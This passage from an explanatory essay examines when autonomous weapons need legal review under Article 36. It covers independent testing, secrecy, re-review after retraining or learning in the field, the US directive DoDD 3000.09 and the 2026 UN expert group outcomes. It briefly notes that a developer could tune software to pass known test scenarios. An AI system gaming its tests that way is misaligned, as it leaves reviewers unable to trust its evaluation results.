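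Goussac and Boulanin also want states to remain able to test suppliers' claims independently. The state should hide some of its test scenarios from the developer, who could otherwise tune the software to pass them. But testing takes time, and many militaries are under pressure to buy AI faster. Goussac and Boulanin warn that governments may cut back the steps that implement their legal obligations.

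Article 36 places the duty of legal review on the state, so a state cannot legally take a developer's own review on trust, even though that would be quicker. The notes to Law and the Future of War's *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, a podcast interview with Copeland, raise this possibility. According to Vestner and Borgesano, even a review by the state that offers the software does not relieve the buyer of its own obligation. The buyer may have signed different treaties and may fight in different terrain. A developer's review can still be useful evidence if the buyer sees the data behind it. At the time of the interview, Copeland was both serving in the Australian Defence Force and a director of International Weapons Review, a law practice that specialises in reviewing weapons with new technology.

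### Secret reviews

Even with all the data, a state still judges its own weapon, usually in secret and without international oversight. Article 36, a British campaign group and co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected to this in a 2016 briefing, expecting narrow readings of the law and inconsistent, permissive results. It added that the known review teams were small and made up largely of lawyers, and that there was little evidence of reviews keeping problematic weapons out of service. That last claim is hard to assess, because a state that dropped a weapon after a bad review might not disclose it.

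The group wanted states to negotiate a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control. In early United Nations talks, states that favoured a ban or new legal limits were also wary of relying on reviews. A post in Articles of War acknowledges that they had good reasons, although agreement on the value of reviews has since grown.

Goussac and Liivoja answer the charge of secrecy by arguing that a state can disclose how it conducts reviews, at what stages and against which standards, while protecting its findings and the technical detail. Several states have done so for weapons in general. The UK government (2016) published an account of its process, and SIPRI (2017) compiled the procedures of nine countries, including Germany, Sweden and the United States. Copeland wrote in the 2023 thesis that no state had made public how it reviews autonomous weapons. Governments began to do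 so two years later in presentations in Geneva.

If a state discloses its test method, outsiders can check whether the tests are sensible, but not whether the state approves weapons that fail them. Publishing the results would help outsiders check this, but it would also show an enemy how to make the weapon less reliable, for example by creating smoke.

An independent body with security clearance could see the unpublished results and confirm that the trials took place and that the weapon met the state's published standard, without revealing the conditions in which it performs worst. In its briefing, the campaign group looked for lessons in how Britain and the European Union regulate nuclear power, medicines and pesticides, and suggested that weapons reviews might also benefit from independent bodies that enforce compliance.

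## When a changed or retrained weapon needs a new review

A test record describes one version of a weapon in the conditions of its trials. For years afterwards, armies move their weapons to new theatres, patch the software and retrain the models. For an ordinary weapon, one review near the end of procurement may be enough unless the weapon is later modified. Sanders and Copeland consider this approach too narrow for an autonomous weapon system and want legal review to continue throughout its life.

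### Copeland's three stages

In Articles of War, Copeland divides this longer review into three stages. In the *informative* stage, lawyers explain the state's legal obligations to the weapon's designers and developers. In the *determinative* stage, the state decides whether the weapon is lawful before its forces use it in armed conflict. In the *governance* stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in use. Copeland's book places an early self-assessment in the informative stage, and test and evaluation in the determinative stage. Under governance, it covers environmental and operational certification, functional re-review, and the relationship between Article 36 and Article 82 of the same treaty.

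The depot gun can illustrate certification, although the example is not Copeland's. A certificate might state that the gun met the legal standard in daylight and light dust, at up to 200 metres, while guarding a fenced depot with a soldier watching its camera feed. An officer who wants to use the gun at a foggy river crossing can see that the certificate does not cover those conditions. The army may not learn of less visible changes, such as local shepherds starting to carry rifles.

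A re-review does not have to repeat the whole original review. If a change affects only how the gun selects people, the ammunition and the wounds are the same, so the reviewer can go back through the eight elements for that function alone.

Article 82 requires states to have legal advisers available to help commanders apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, though the ICRC and most states known to conduct reviews treat a modified weapon as new. A gun that the state adopted long ago and moves unchanged from a desert to a port is neither new nor modified. Under Article 82, a legal adviser can still address the move, because the job covers the commander's ongoing operations. But the adviser only gives advice, whereas Article 36 obliges the state to reach a decision.

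### Four kinds of change

A weapon may need a new review when its setting changes, even if its software does not. If the army moves the depot gun from a dry market town to a wet port, the recorded test results remain accurate, but some no longer help in assessing the gun. Trials of how quickly a soldier can stop it still hold, while recognition scores hold only for the clothing, vehicles and weather that both places share. Sanders and Copeland give this as a reason for continued review, because a new environment may expose the system to data unlike the data in its original assessment. Any departure from the certified conditions should trigger a new review, even if the gun stays where it is. For example, traders may move their stalls up to the fence, or attackers may start dressing as porters.

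A weapon needs a new review when an update affects a targeting function or the human control on which the earlier review relied. When a developer updates ordinary code, engineers can often show which parts of the system the update affects. Evidence about the other parts remains valid after a check that the update hasn't broken them. Adding a maintenance screen should not require a new legal review. The soldier's chance to intervene may be part of the reason the weapon passed its earlier review, so an update that cuts the delay between choosing a target and firing from four seconds to one should require a new review, even if it doesn't change target recognition.

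The effects of retraining on new data are harder to contain. Adding pictures of one vehicle changes numbers that the model uses to recognise all vehicles, so it may get worse at something nobody meant to change. Test results for the ammunition, the mount and the camera remain valid, and the test scenarios and legal standard can be reused. But the recognition scores were measured on the old model, so they don't establish how well the retrained one recognises vehicles.

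Testers can recover some of that evidence by running both models on the same recordings. If the old model is wrong in at most 1 percent of encounters and the two models disagree in 0.4 percent, the new model is wrong in at most 1.4 percent, because each of its errors is either one the old model also made or a disagreement between them. People can inspect each disagreement. This limit applies only to encounters like the recorded ones, so it gives no assurance about the new vehicle. Retraining any model that performs a targeting function should therefore trigger at least a short re-review, and reviewers can use the test results to decide how deep it goes.

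A weapon that learns during use changes without anyone ordering the change or giving it a version number. Two guns that were identical on delivery may behave differently after a month at different depots. The original tests show only how the guns behaved on delivery, so they become less informative with every adjustment. Nothing will prompt a new review unless the state has set a date for one or a limit on what the gun may learn.

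### Small changes, large changes and the US directive

Sanders and Copeland sort changes by size. A field legal review that builds on the earlier reviews could deal with small operational changes. More significant ones, such as introducing machine learning or improving the AI's ability to reason about context, may need analysis at the strategic level of government. Most retraining falls between these, and size is a poor guide to legal effect. A few hundred new training images might put civilians at risk, whereas engineers could rewrite half the code in the gun's maintenance log without doing so.

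The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses a better test. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend installations, but only against materiel targets, so the depot gun, which fires at people, would need approval. A modified weapon must go through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to take it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

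That gives officials a document to check the change against. It also gives developers a reason to seek a very broad approval at the start, which is acceptable only if the trials were equally broad.

The directive has separate rules for retesting. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, later changes must be tested to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or environment that call for more tests. A change too small to need senior approval can therefore still produce new test data, and a field reviewer in Sanders and Copeland's scheme would need such data too.

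Legal review is also required for any intended modification, with no mention of a substantial difference. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the duty to conduct a legal review, but it does remove the step at which senior officials check that someone has done one.

The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the update alongside measures to speed up the adoption of AI for national security. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked what would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing. The update was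 still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) called for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 triggers are the ones to compare.

### Tanks under tyres

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a hypothetical case from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. The army using those weapons wants a software update, perhaps within hours.

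Before the update, the software is unchanged but is operating in a new setting. The weapon misses tanks, which is a military problem. Its record with civilian vehicles still applies because civilians have not changed anything, and commanders can lawfully keep using it within its existing limits.

Retraining the model on pictures of tanks covered with tyres creates a legal risk, because the model may learn to treat the tyres themselves as a sign of a tank. The weapon could then attack a lorry carrying tyres, a roadside repair shop or a silage heap under a sheet weighed down with old tyres. The existing test scenarios might well miss this, since their designers had no reason to include tyres.

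In a few hours, testers could compare the two models on stored recordings and test the new one on pictures of civilian objects with tyres, but they could not hold live trials in every combination of light, distance and terrain. A careful reviewer might therefore release the update with restrictions. The army could have a soldier confirm every target that only the new model recognises, or use the update only where there are no civilians. Targets that both models recognise could stay under the old certificate. The reviewer could lift the restrictions as more test results came in.

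It is less clear who should make this decision. Under Sanders and Copeland's approach, the update could count as small, since the task, the targets and the place are the same. The US directive includes expected countermeasures among its triggers, so the same update might need senior approval twice, unless the original approval already allowed for disguised tanks. Arguably it should have, since the directive calls for tests against adaptive adversaries. The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. An army that buys weapons on this condition can expect to retrain them in a hurry, and should decide who will review the retraining before it deploys them.

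### Letting unit lawyers review first

Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid. The National Security Law Division, a central office, must then review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine.

The officers propose that lawyers in the units conduct the first review, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft a review while soldiers experiment with a weapon, and the central office would complete it after the army buys the weapon. During operations, the army could delegate more. In one version, headquarters reviews the base system and lawyers in the theatre review modifications to it. The officers also suggest a fast-track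 board, with AI helping to screen and prioritise cases, and want a stricter definition of a substantial modification. They leave open when retraining a weapon against new enemy tactics would count as one.

Nothing in Article 36 prevents this kind of delegation, because the treaty places the duty on the state without specifying an office. Article 82 already puts lawyers close to commanders, and the United States has not objected to that article, though it is not a party to the Protocol. A unit lawyer would also know things headquarters might not, such as which farms near the front still have people on them.

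The main risk is pressure on the lawyer, who works beside a commander who wants the update tonight and whose soldiers may die without it. The lawyer may also have no engineer to explain the test results, a problem similar to Buchan's concern about reviews in the field. Two brigades could reach opposite conclusions about the same software. If final approval comes weeks later, people affected by the weapon in the meantime have only the provisional review to protect them.

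The version with a central review of the base system deals with these risks best. Headquarters could decide beforehand which tests an update must pass, what score it needs and which changes no unit may approve. The unit lawyer would check the results against those conditions and could add restrictions, but could not lower the standard. For the tyre update, headquarters would prepare a set of civilian test images before the war, and tyres would be added to it when the update is made.

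### Weapons that learn in the field

A critic might accept all this for updates that people release, but argue that reviewing a weapon before deployment is meaningless if it evolves in use, because the version that passed will no longer exist by the time the weapon fires.

This objection goes too far. Learning starts from the delivered model, so a review can still reject a weapon that confuses civilians with soldiers from the start. The review also covers the ammunition, the off switch and the other parts that do not learn. The objection does hold for the evidence about the function that learns, and more trials before deployment won't solve that problem.

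An army can keep its weapons from changing in the field by freezing their software. Each weapon records what it encounters but does not adjust itself. Engineers use the recordings from every unit to train a new version, which goes through testing and re-review before anyone receives it. All the weapons then have the same software, with one test record. However, they adapt more slowly, which could get soldiers killed if the enemy changes tactics daily or jams the link that delivers updates.

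A state that does not want to freeze the software might let the weapon learn and have lawyers inspect it regularly in the field. Sanders and Copeland propose something similar when they call for ongoing review of a weapon's "self-initiated changes". McFarland and Assaad argued in 2023 that such field reviews are lawful only within limits set by the legal risk that the learning creates. Article 36 is preventive because it requires a decision before a state adopts a weapon. If a gun learns a new behaviour on Monday and a lawyer inspects it on Friday, the gun has operated for four days in a way that nobody reviewed.

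McFarland and Assaad propose that each review cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review. If the reviewer cannot be confident about that, the state has to hold reviews more often or restrict the learning. They also distinguish between getting better at a fixed task and acquiring new behaviour. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target needs no new review, as long as the improvement does not increase the risk of unlawful harm. It does need one if it learns to engage targets closer to civilians than the original review assumed.

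That distinction is sensible but hard to enforce from inside the software. A separate program can stop the gun from firing outside a marked area, whatever the gun has learned, but no equally simple program can stop it from firing at civilians, because the program would first have to recognise them, and recognition may be what is changing. Improved aim can also have legal effects. For example, a gun may learn to fire sooner because it then hits more often, which would leave people less time to surrender.

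The case for bounded learning is therefore strongest for functions such as steering, or aiming at a target that a person has already approved, with a fixed minimum delay before firing. Freezing the software is the safer rule for functions that choose whom to attack. McFarland and Assaad acknowledge that field inspections also face practical obstacles, such as reaching the weapons during combat and examining a large force in which each unit has learned something different. Copeland's governance stage can answer their legal objection if the state approves the permitted changes to a weapon before they happen, but not if the state only monitors the weapon.

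### What governments agreed in 2026

A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons spent three years drafting common language on these questions. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that governments should conduct legal reviews, test weapons with realistic simulations, and review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The draft would also have kept weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning, but it contained no performance standard.

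The wording changed before adoption. According to an automatic transcript of the final week, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that the text now used "material" because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" also leaves unclear how much retraining requires a new review. Peru wanted to keep the provisions on legal reviews, including for modified weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Turkey stated its understanding that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards beyond existing IHL.

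The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair presented it afterwards, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The chair said these measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

The report's definition of these weapons covers weapons and technological components "operating together", which may widen the scope of reviews. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the combination of sensors and weapons in a network may vary with the circumstances, and that Article 36 might then apply to equipment that is not itself a weapon. On that reading, connecting the depot gun to a new surveillance drone could require a new review even if the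 gun itself is unchanged.

None of this is binding. In November, the 128 states parties to the convention under which the expert group works could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) describes its legal status as unsettled in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Until then, each state decides for itself, under Article 36 and its own rules, when a changed weapon needs another review.
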